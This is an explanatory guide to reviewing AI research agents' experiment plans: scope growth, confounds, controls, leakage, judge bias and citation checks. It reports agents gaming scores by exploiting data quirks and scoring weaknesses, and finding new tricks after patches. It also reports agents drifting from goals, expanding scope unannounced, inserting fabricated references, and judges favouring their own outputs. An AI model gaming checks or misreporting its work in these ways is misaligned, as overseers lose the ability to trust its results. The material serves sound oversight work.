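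A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The nine agents improved faster and ended with better results when each was assigned a different broad direction at the start than when they chose their own. When they chose, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

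Wen and colleagues found that more detailed instructions made the agents' results worse. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to a full training run, than when they had no prescribed sequence, because they could not pause to run a small test of a doubtful premise. Giving them a large pool of specific ideas written in advance also led to much worse results. Both comparisons come from development runs that were not repeated at full scale.

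The agents were looking for any method that would raise a score, and that kind of search benefits from freedom. But an experiment that has to answer one question needs a fixed comparison, measurement and decision rule, or the agent can move towards whichever result looks best. A sensible brief fixes what will count as an answer and lets the agent decide how to order the work, debug and run any small pilot tests. Safdar and Saadeldin's experience supports this approach, as they attribute most of their agent's cautious behaviour to a workflow that only allowed it to keep or discard one change at a time.

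Wen and colleagues' agents also raised the score without solving the problem, by exploiting accidental patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to patch the environment. Limiting the number of scored attempts stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict. A list of prohibited shortcuts will therefore always be incomplete. A better safeguard is a final test on data the agent has never used, with the overseer controlling both the data and the scoring.

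A final test of this kind also shows how far a result extends. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and tried them on mathematics and code. One worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. They then tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect the problem was how they extracted the model's preferences. But the agents had worked only with models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and a brief that asks for a method to use in production should require a test at production scale.

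### How scope grows in a conversation

Once drafting begins, a plan grows mostly because the researcher agrees to the agent's suggestions. For example, the agent suggests another dataset as a check on robustness, and the researcher says yes because refusing would seem careless. Each suggestion has a benefit, but nobody adds up the time and resources they would take together.

Agents working alone show a similar pattern, which Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal, even though each step is reasonable locally. In one of their examples, an agent identified the actress it needed in its first search but ran three more searches about the same film before moving on. They trained a second model to watch for such detours. It intervened about once per task and raised scores on question-answering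 tasks by 6.66 points. Without this training, the second model raised scores by only 1.84 points, and it made a team of five agents perform worse. An overseer probably can't rely on a model that hasn't been trained for the job to keep a plan within its scope.

Some additions to a plan are necessary, however. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has auditors distinguish between the work a user requested, the extra work needed to do it, and work that expands the scope. The auditors also flag expansions that the agent never mentions and unrequested changes that accumulate. In the filtering plan, counting refusals is necessary extra work because a chatbot can lower its rate of false statements by refusing to answer. Testing a second language expands the scope.

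A plan can also retain steps that were added for a request the researcher has since withdrawn. Suppose the researcher asks for Spanish test questions and later drops the idea. The agent deletes the questions but keeps the bilingual annotators it had scheduled to check the judge's marks.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, measured how much such changes of mind hurt performance. They took tasks with checkable answers, in areas such as coding, mathematics and database queries, and spread each one over a conversation in which a simulated user later replaced some details and withdrew some demands. They included a withdrawn demand only if obeying it would change the grade. On 627 tasks, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 out of 1 as the conversations accumulated more superseded information.

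Little of the loss came from the conversations getting longer. In a control condition, the user gave the whole task at the start and then confirmed, for the same number of turns, that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when the task came in one message and 0.469 when the user kept changing it. The eight models in the main comparison each solved 58% to 64% of the tasks completely from a single message, but only 18% to 26% after the hardest conversations. The effect varied with the kind of task, and scores for choosing the right software functions rose slightly. None of the tasks involved planning an experiment.

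*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also found that models struggle to follow a user who reveals a task gradually, revises it or switches to another. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports a performance drop of about 30% when users supply a task in pieces. It attributes much of the drop to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, which grows when users don't correct a wrong assumption. Rewriting users' messages to make their intent explicit recovered much of the lost performance.

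### Reminders and fresh starts

An overseer can respond to drift by reminding the agent of the constraints. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?* with models that played customers in simulated conversations about shopping and flights. At each turn, they measured the divergence *D* between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for behaviour consistent with the customer's goal. They then fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, Δ*D* = *a* + *bD*. Drift should settle at *D* = −*a*/*b*, where the expected change is zero.

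The divergence leveled off instead of growing without limit. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the level at which it settled from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reminders also raised an AI judge's ratings of how well the models kept to their goals, though in some cases the drift resumed afterwards. The models were small and are now old, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

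Starting a new conversation with only the final requirements may work better than reminding the model of them in the old one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 after conversations in which the requirements changed. Adding the correct final requirements to the end of the same conversations raised the score to 0.549, and giving the model only those requirements, in a single message, raised it to 0.778. The old material evidently interferes even when the correct version is present. Two systems that automatically condensed the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, about the same as leaving it unchanged. A summary can keep an old value beside its replacement, or keep a conclusion that depended on the old value.

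Handing the old conversation to a better model may not fix the drift either. In the investment simulation, all the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to their goal when they started fresh, even under pressure to abandon it, but several lost it when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. A new session should therefore begin with the brief and the current plan, not the transcript. Rereading the brief at the start of each session may also help with the instruction drift that Kirgis and colleagues saw in runs lasting several days.

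### How clinical trials grow

People let plans grow too, including in medical research. According to CTTI (2026), a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, the average late-stage drug trial had 14 endpoints, or outcomes to measure, in 2015 and 18 in 2025. The number of procedures rose from 187 to 301.

Plans continue to grow after approval. Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 100 publicly funded British trials and found that 90 had changed their methods after ethical approval. Of the 846 changes, 348 only clarified the existing text, but additions outnumbered reductions by 167 to 87. Changes to the outcomes measured included 50 additions and 22 reductions. The trials' documents gave a reason for only 24% of all changes.

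Many of these changes may have been justified. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers 950 trial protocols from 16 drug companies and research contractors. The share with at least one amendment had risen from 57% in 2015 to 76%, and 77% of the amendments counted as unavoidable. Earlier studies cited in *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* judged that between a third and 45% were avoidable. In the 2024 study, an amendment took an average of 260 days from when someone saw the need for it to final approval. Such a delay discourages people from amending a trial, but it does not restrain a research agent, which can rewrite its plan in seconds.

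Repeated changes can also alter what a study is about. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* warns that successive changes to a trial's entry criteria may leave it with a very different group of patients from the one it was designed to study.

Trial researchers have developed a simple way to find surplus procedures in a plan by linking each procedure to the most important endpoint it serves. For *Insights Informing Strategies for Optimizing the Collection of Clinical Trial Data*, Getz, Botto and colleagues (2025) had drug companies do this for 105 protocols. Nearly a third of the procedures either served no main endpoint or standard requirement, or repeated a measurement more often than necessary. Companies often justified the extra procedures as exploratory or possibly useful in future.

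People may be too generous when they apply this test to their own plans. In *A Case Study Assessment on the Rationale for, and Relevance of, Non-Core* (2023), reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration classed 26% of procedures as non-core, while the companies classed 18% that way. The reviewers looked at only 80 procedures from three trials, and the companies rated 700 from 19, so some of the difference may come from the choice of trials. *Using systematic data categorisation to quantify the types of data collected* advises researchers to agree on the outcomes with the people who will use the results, and then to resist additions that lack a compelling reason.

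### Checking revisions against a baseline

The same test works for an agent's plan. The first complete draft that fits the brief becomes version 1, and the overseer saves it unchanged. With every later version, the agent lists the differences from version 1 and how each one affects the cost and the number of comparisons. Comparing only with the previous version would hide gradual growth, because a plan can double in size through ten small revisions. The overseer should also check for differences with ordinary file-comparison software, in case the agent leaves one out.

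For each addition, the overseer asks which question it serves. An addition belongs in the plan if the answer to the brief's question would be unreliable without it. If it serves some other worthwhile question, it goes on a list for later studies, and if nobody can name a question, the overseer refuses it. In the filtering example, the decisions might look like this:

| Change from version 1 | Question it serves | Decision |
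|---|---|---|
| Count refusals separately | Did false statements fall only because the chatbot answered less often? | Accept |
| Add two test sets | Does filtering help on other subjects? | Later study |
| Add two model sizes | Does the effect depend on size? | Later study |
| Score the politeness of answers | None that bears on the release | Refuse |
| Hire bilingual annotators | None, now that the Spanish questions are gone | Refuse |

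Before approval, the agent writes the whole plan again in a new session, using only the brief, version 1 and the changes the overseer accepted. The overseer reads it from beginning to end. Anything unfamiliar is a leftover or a new addition, and goes through the same test. Changes after approval need a recorded amendment.

This step may need only a plain restatement. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that keeps a running list of the requirements still in force, which raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, but they could not show that it beat simple recaps using the same amount of computing. Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure on experiment plans, so the case for it rests on these conversation studies and the experience of clinical trials.

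### From one comparison to 36

Suppose the researcher had instead accepted every suggestion. Version 1 makes one comparison, between a filtered and an unfiltered model on one test set with one metric. Using three test sets makes three comparisons, repeating them at three model sizes makes nine, and scoring each with four metrics makes 36. The researcher would also have to train six models instead of two.

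If filtering has no effect on any of these measures and the 36 tests are independent, the formula for repeated analyses at the 5% threshold puts the chance of at least one false positive at

1 − 0.95^36 ≈ 0.84,

or about 84%, and the average number of false positives is 1.8. The agent could then report that filtering makes the medium-sized model more truthful on the second test set, with a significant result to back it up.

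Because all four metrics score the same answers, the true chance would usually fall between 5% (the figure if all 36 tests always agreed) and 84%, but the overseer can't easily work out where.

One remedy is to name a single primary outcome before the run, such as the rate of false statements on the original test set at the original model size. Only that result determines whether the team adopts filtering, so the risk of a false positive in the decision stays at 5%. The agent can still report the other 35 comparisons, as long as it reports all of them and labels them exploratory.

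If a positive result on any of the 36 tests would lead the team to act, the plan needs a correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

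Correction reduces statistical power. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false statements from 20% to 15%, a single test at the 5% threshold needs about 900 answers from each model. At the Bonferroni threshold, it needs about 1,900. With the 200 answers in the agent's first draft, correction would reduce the chance of detecting the fall from about 25% to 3%. Since the team has to decide about only one chatbot, naming a primary outcome is the better choice.

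## Finding confounds and unfair comparisons

A primary outcome and a large sample protect the filtering experiment against chance, but not against confounds. If something other than the quality of the dialogues lowers the rate of false statements, asking more questions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong effect.

According to Ding and colleagues, agents check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely check that the conditions differed only in the variable under test. The survey describes independent checks for confounds in agent-designed comparisons as "close to absent". It also finds that agents often fail to identify the result that would count against their hypothesis.

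An overseer can look for confounds and unfair comparisons before any code exists by listing everything that differs between the conditions, diagramming how each difference could affect the outcome, and asking what result would appear if the hypothesis were false.

### Listing the differences

For the filtering plan, the list might look like this:

| What differs | All data | Filtered data | How it could change the result | Remedy |
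|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of dialogues | Mixed | High | This is the effect under test | None |
| Amount of training | 100,000 dialogues | 60,000 dialogues | A model trained for fewer steps may behave differently | Add a model trained on a random 60,000 |
| Topics | All | Those the filter favours | The filter may remove subjects that invite errors | Match the topics |
| Length of answers | Unknown | Perhaps shorter | Short answers contain fewer statements to get wrong | Request equal lengths |
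| Training settings | Tuned earlier | Copied | The settings may suit one dataset better | Tune both with equal effort |
| Judge | No link to the data | May be related to the filter | The judge may favour the style the filter selected | Unrelated judge, blind scoring |
| Random seed | One run | One run | One model may be lucky | Several runs of each |

The easiest way to fill in such a table is to follow the experiment from raw data through training and answering to scoring. The agent can write the first version, but it should give actual values, because an entry such as "same settings" is an assumption.

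Randomisation is the only remedy that also deals with differences nobody has listed. When researchers randomly assign thousands of users to two versions of a product, the users' other characteristics even out between the groups on average. A comparison of two trained models has far fewer units to assign, so researchers usually have to control the differences one by one.

Matching makes the conditions equal on characteristics the researchers choose, but it can't remove differences they didn't think to match. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) used matching to test a filter for artificial course reviews. It paired reviews that the filter rated highly with reviews it rated poorly, so that both groups covered the same topics and had a similar length and balance of opinion. Models trained on the highly rated group still did better in all three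 runs, so length or topic is an unlikely explanation.

### Drawing the possible causes

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the filtering plan, at least three paths lead from the filter to the outcome:

- filter → better dialogues → fewer false statements
- filter → fewer dialogues → fewer false statements
- filter → shorter answers → fewer false statements

The hypothesis concerns only the path through better dialogues. If that path had no effect, the other two paths could still produce rates of 20% and 15%, so the experiment the agent drafted can't show whether the hypothesis is true.

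The diagram also shows which variables to hold constant. Suppose the agent had instead compared existing chatbots trained on filtered and unfiltered data. A rich developer might both filter more and train better models, so the comparison would have to hold the developer's resources constant. The filter itself may change answer length, however, so holding length constant would remove part of the filter's total effect. That is right for a claim about accuracy, but wrong if the team only wants to know what filtering will do to its product.

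Some variables should not be controlled for or used to select data. For example, if filtering and accuracy both affect whether users rate an answer as helpful, and the agent analysed only answers rated helpful, this selection could create or hide a relationship between filtering and accuracy.

Agents missed a necessary comparison in a study of racial bias in medicine. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives agents the question from a published study but withholds the design. The original researchers had removed all indications of race from clinical notes, added back one racial label at a time, and compared a language model's predictions. All four agents skipped the race-free baseline and added labels to notes that still contained demographic clues. If the labels then made no difference, the model might be ignoring race or might already have inferred it from the clues.

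No agent scored above 34.2 out of 100 for matching the published findings, and two scored zero. The agents did much better when the question largely determined the procedure. For example, one scored 91.7 on a question about how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so newer agents may recognise the need for a control more often.

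### Separating the filter from the amount of data

To separate quality from quantity, the researcher adds a third model, trained on 60,000 dialogues chosen at random. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Training data | Rate of false statements |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 dialogues | 20% |
| Random 60,000 | 16% |
| Filtered 60,000 | 15% |

Training on fewer dialogues accounts for 20 − 16 = 4 points, which leaves 16 − 15 = 1 point for the filter. Under the original plan, the researcher would have attributed all five points to the filter. The random and filtered models are trained on the same number of dialogues for the same number of steps, so neither factor can explain the last point. But if the filter tends to keep short dialogues, the random set will contain more text, and the researcher should match the total number of words as well.

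Even that one-point fall is uncertain. With 2,000 questions per model, treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.2. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference would require more than 20,000 answers from each model. These calculations account only for random variation in which questions were on the test. A different random subset or training seed could also change the rates, so a general claim about the filter needs several models per condition.

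The control also affects the practical decision. Under the decision rule in the brief, a fall from 20% to 15% justifies adopting the filter. But deleting dialogues at random achieves most of that improvement without a filter, so the team should compare filtering with random deletion.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a real version of this experiment. Their filter used a language model to forecast which kinds of misbehaviour a dataset would cause and to remove the conversations responsible. It removed 244 of 1,000 conversations. Their original control deleted half the data at random, about twice as much as the filter, so they added one that also deleted 244 conversations. The table shows how many percentage points training added to each model's rate of misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions.

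| Model | No filtering | Filtered | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter seems to help all three models when compared with no filtering. It also beat the matched control, random deletion, on two of them. On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better, and a second, independent selection by the filter gave the same ordering. Whether having less data helped or hurt also varied by model, so an overseer can't safely guess whether it will improve or worsen a result.

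A difference in sample size can hide an effect as well as imitate one. In *Meaning Contracts* (2026), removing 8.2% of the sentences from a dataset cut the share of a model's layers showing the effect from 98% to 66%. With equal sample sizes in every group, the share returned to 97%.

Random selection can also be a strong baseline. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared it with five methods that choose training examples by difficulty, and found it consistently competitive and often the best. But in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), one method beat random selection by an average of two points, even when the comparison included the compute used for selection. A fair budget for the filtering plan should include the compute used to run the filter.

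### Dealing with answer length

The remaining point could still come from shorter answers. The judge marks a whole answer false if it contains a false statement, so a longer answer has more chances to fail. If each statement has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, an answer with *k* statements fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 2%, answers with 8.6 statements on average fail about 16% of the time, and answers with 8.0 fail about 15% of the time. The filtered model could therefore gain the full percentage point by making about 7% fewer statements per answer, without becoming any more accurate.

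Counting errors per statement does not fully solve the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies and varied only the requested length. At 100 words, 94.5% of its factual statements were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. To test whether early mistakes caused later ones, they gave the model a false opening sentence. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% correct, against 90.8%). They concluded that accuracy falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, so a model that stops early also looks more accurate per statement.

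A better remedy is to ask all three models for answers of the same length and check that they make a similar number of statements. Selecting answers of similar length afterwards is riskier, because the models may reach that length on different questions. The researcher should also count correct statements, since a chatbot can avoid errors by leaving out useful information.

If the team would be happy with shorter answers, it should add another condition in which the model trained on all the data is told to be brief. That would show whether changing the prompt can replace the filter.

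### What positive and negative controls can show

A negative control repeats the procedure without the ingredient that is supposed to matter. If the effect remains, something else is producing it. The random subset is a negative control for the filter's choice of dialogues. A positive control contains an effect the researcher knows is there, and tests whether the experiment can detect it. If the experiment can't, a null result in the main comparison is weak evidence that there is no effect.

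Researchers have used random rewards as a negative control in reinforcement learning, where a model normally receives a reward for each correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on rewarding correct answers, though the control couldn't show what caused it.

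One possible explanation was that test data had leaked into Qwen's training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) then repeated the training on new arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Checking the Checkers* still treats the cause as unsettled, because studies supporting different explanations used different prompts, settings and models.

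Chen, Lee and colleagues' study also includes, in effect, a positive control. They made flattering, uncritical business advice 10% of a dataset and tested whether the filter could counteract it. Filtering removed 26% of the misalignment that training added in one model and 59% in another, while deleting half the data at random did not help. This shows that the filter can catch planted examples of that kind, but it doesn't show that ordinary data contain enough of them to make filtering worthwhile.

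In the chatbot experiment, the team could add a few thousand dialogues containing known false statements as a positive control. If the filter misses them, or if removing them doesn't change the measured rate, the team should fix the filter or the measurement before running the main comparison. Passing this test would show only that the experiment can detect an effect about as large as the planted one.

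*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes a research agent with both kinds of control built in. Before the agent's code analyses real data, it runs on artificial datasets, some with a known effect, some with no effect, and some that deliberately violate the study's assumptions. The code should recover the known effect and report the violations.

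They tested the system on 33 causal questions, each in an explicit and a vague version. It never reported an effect in the opposite direction from the reference answer. A plain language model did so once, but that difference is too small to establish an advantage. The system's estimates were not consistently closer to the reference answers than the plain model's. It raised more warnings and withheld more conclusions than the plain model, which gives an overseer something to investigate.

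### Weak baselines and incomplete ablations

Many unfair comparisons in machine learning come from carefully tuning the new method but barely tuning the old one. Developers of new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, have often claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. In one widely copied recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

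Giving both methods identical settings is also unfair, because the best settings can differ between methods. Weight decay, for example, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. A plan should give each method the same number of tuning attempts and a suitable range of settings, and choose the winner in the same way. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including the learning rate and batch size. An overseer can compare the agent's plan with this list.

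A new method can still beat a carefully tuned baseline. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared other optimizers with a well-tuned AdamW on four tasks. On two tasks, none of them beat AdamW, and on a third the gains were tiny, but on the fourth, two were clearly better.

The agent that studied personality traits for Kirgis and colleagues gave a rival method the same training budget only after an AI reviewer had rejected its first draft. The result overturned the paper's main claim. If the plan had required that comparison from the start, the agent could have spent its remaining time on a better idea.

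Ablations can mislead as well. If removing either of two new components alone leaves the score unchanged, both may be useless, or each may compensate for the loss of the other. The researcher can distinguish these cases only by testing a version with neither component. If removing a component also makes the model smaller, the researcher should replace it with a neutral component of the same size.

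*FML-bench* (2026) shows how to isolate one part of a complicated system, in this case a research agent's strategy. It compares agents with different strategies but gives them all the same code editor, means of running experiments, display of results and separation of test data. Differences in their scores are therefore much easier to attribute to strategy than in the many coding experiments that change the model and its harness at the same time.

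### Leaked test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the model or the people and agents developing it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three routes. Items from the same source can end up in both the training and test sets, test items can be near-copies of training items, and a developer can test so often that the scores start to guide the design. *ASIA* (2026) describes a subtle version of repeated testing, in which an agent was not allowed to use test results to choose a model but its log still displayed them.

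A clean split of the researcher's own data may not keep test answers from the model. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some base models, which have had no further training for particular tasks, could reproduce complete test questions and answers. Giving no credit for those items changed the models' ranking. Agents with web access can also find answers during the test, which *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) identifies as one reason for their high scores.

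If leakage affects both conditions equally, it inflates both scores and may hide a real difference by pushing both towards the maximum. It becomes a confound when it helps one condition more than the other. In the filtering plan, for example, well-written test questions might resemble the dialogues the filter keeps. The researcher should search the training data for near-copies, keep all items from one source on the same side of the split, and save some newly written questions for a single final test.

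*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a way to check an agent for leakage, in which the researcher deliberately corrupts a known share of the test labels. If 10% of the labels in a two-way classification task are wrong, even a model that has learned the true rule should score only about 90%. A score well above that suggests the agent has used the test labels.

### Related judges and tests that can't show the effect

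An AI judge may favour models that resemble it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favoured models trained on data from a related model. The average bias score was 23.6% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, 8.9% for models from the same series, and 2.8% for different series from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

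A high score from a related judge may also be deserved. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a fully crossed design, in which judges from several families score the same sets of answers, so that researchers can estimate a family's quality separately from its judges' favouritism. *CoEval* (2026) takes a simpler approach and excludes any judge made by the same company as the model it would score.

In the chatbot experiment, the judge should also be unrelated to the model behind the quality filter. Otherwise, the filter may train the chatbot to write in a style that the judge favours. Removing the labels and shuffling the answers, known as blind scoring, prevents the judge from using the name of a condition, but the judge can still recognise its style. A person should therefore mark a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

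A fair comparison can still fail if the test gives the method nothing to improve. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a collection of deliberately flawed experiment plans, calls this a blocked mechanism. Chen, Lee and colleagues ran into this problem with a fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B. Training added almost no misaligned answers under any condition, so no filter could have shown a benefit. The overseer should ask for evidence, perhaps from a small pilot, that the unfiltered chatbot makes the kind of errors that filtering should prevent.

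### Which confounds to fix and which to accept

No design removes every confound, so an overseer who insists on a perfect comparison will never approve a plan. Some confounds are too small to matter, and some can't be separated from the thing being tested. It makes sense to prioritize those that could reverse the conclusion. To identify them, the overseer estimates how far and in which direction each confound would push the result, and compares that with the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

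When the advantage is only one point, answer length is among the most important confounds, because slightly shorter answers could explain the whole result. Differences between training runs could easily be just as large. A slight difference in the processors used for training can probably be ignored. Copying the unfiltered model's settings probably puts the filtered model at a disadvantage, so the overseer could accept this if the filtered model wins anyway. If it loses, the copied settings are a serious problem because they might be the reason.

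When the size of a confound is uncertain, varying it in an experiment is more informative than arguing about it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained for long enough did better on unfiltered web text than on filtered text. One filter kept only about 2% of the text, so a shortage of data might have explained the result. A further experiment gave the filtered condition roughly ten times as much text, and unfiltered text still produced better results. The two conditions still differed in quantity, but that difference became a less convincing explanation. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that rerunning an experiment with one controlled change provides much stronger evidence than inspecting a finished study.

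The overseer can accept a confound that is impractical to remove if the agent narrows the claim to match. Chen, Lee and colleagues did this when they compared training a model to forecast misbehaviour on correct answers alone with training it on written reasoning that had led to good forecasts. The model being trained rarely predicted misbehaviour, so it produced acceptable reasoning for only 34% of the cases where misbehaviour occurred, compared with 87% of the others. The reasoning data therefore contained about half the natural share of misbehaviour. Because this imbalance could explain why training on reasoning did worse, they limited their conclusion to this way of collecting reasoning rather than claiming that reasoning is unhelpful in general.

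In the filtering plan, it may be reasonable to accept topic as a confound, since poor dialogues could be concentrated in certain subjects and matching on topic would discard much of the data. The claim would then narrow from "filtering makes language models more truthful" to something like "at equal answer length, this chatbot makes fewer false statements when trained on dialogues this filter selects than when trained on the same number of randomly chosen dialogues". This narrower claim leaves open whether the filter works by improving the quality of the dialogues or by changing their topics.

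## Testing the assumptions a plan depends on

Even with a random subset for comparison and answers of equal length, the filtering experiment depends on assumptions that nobody has checked. The agent assumes that the filter removes dialogues containing false statements, that the chatbot currently gives false answers 20% of the time, and that the judge can recognise those answers. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the experiment may waste the budget even though the comparison is fair.

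### Building an assumption register

Fluent plans often contain unjustified assumptions in subordinate clauses. The agent in the invented example might write, "Since low-quality dialogues are a major source of false statements, we will train on the 60,000 that pass the filter and score the answers with a validated judge." Besides describing two actions, this sentence assumes that low-quality dialogues cause false statements, that passing the filter indicates quality, and that someone has validated the judge on answers like these. Plans often use words such as "since", "standard" and "validated" in place of evidence.

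Looking for such words will miss some assumptions, so it is safer to go through the plan step by step and ask what must be true for each step to work. The overseer records the answers in an assumption register. The agent can draft the register, but every source listed should be something the overseer can open, such as a passage, a dataset or a calculation. It is also useful to enter "none" when an assumption has no source.

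| Kind | What must be true | Source in the draft | Confidence | If false | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Removed dialogues contain more false statements than kept ones | A paper on a different filter | Low | Filtering can't work as proposed | A person reads 100 of each |
| Measurement | The judge recognises false answers | None | Medium | The difference shrinks, or appears where none exists | A person marks a sample blind |
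| Effect size | False answers fall from 20% to 15% | The agent's estimate | Low | The sample is too small | Measure the current rate |
| Feasibility | All the training fits the $2,000 budget | The agent's calculation | High | The money runs out before there is a result | Time a few minutes of training |
| Transfer | A filter threshold chosen on a small model suits the chatbot | A cited paper | Low | The team filters too much or too little | Train the chatbot at a second threshold |

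The overseer should start with assumptions that are doubtful, easy to test, and likely to cause serious problems if false. For example, reading 200 dialogues takes perhaps a day and could reveal a reason to end the project, so it should come before any training.

Separating the five kinds matters because evidence for one is not evidence for another. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, argue that every cheap substitute for a full-scale experiment brings "hidden and sometimes untestable assumptions". In one of their examples, researchers want to know how much private data a language model leaks. Including the data in the model's original training would be too expensive, so they train the finished model on it for several passes. Repeated passes make memorisation more likely, so the experiment tends to overestimate leakage. The researchers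 may measure leakage accurately, but under a different kind of training from the one they want to know about.

### When a small result has to hold at a larger size

Teams often choose training data by testing it on small models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a large web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the other version did better at a slightly higher rate. A team that uses the same settings for every dataset in a small trial can therefore choose the wrong one.

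A very low learning rate made the small trials much more reliable. The small model's ranking of 23 datasets then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models of 1 billion parameters. These rankings are based on how well the models predicted text, and they may not hold for how often a chatbot makes false statements.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also gives some support for using small models. Changes in training data generally affected small and large models similarly, even when the large ones used 175 times as much compute, but the effects could differ when the small model was much smaller than the large one. As König and colleagues point out, small runs alone can't establish that a result will transfer. The plan needs either at least one run at the larger size or a claim limited to the size tested.

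### Checking a cited source

When an assumption is based on a citation, the overseer needs to know whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether the claim applies to the planned experiment.

Non-existent sources have become common enough to justify checking every reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in databases have always left some references unmatched, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, this increase ranged from 0.21% to 1.91% of references across four collections of papers. The researchers estimate that these collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

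Expert review does not reliably remove fabricated references. In a sample of biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still in the published versions. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 contained fabricated citations. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found non-existent references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

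The rise in fabricated references is better established than their exact rate. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher interviewed in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (Lin, 2026), describes an audit of biomedical papers that found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is equivalent to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team identified individual fabrications, whereas Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from the increase in unmatched titles, which may explain much of the gap.

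Topaz began the audit after an AI tool inserted a false reference into a commentary he was polishing. He had checked the references himself, but a journal editor questioned the false one. An overseer should therefore repeat the reference check after the agent's last edit to a plan.

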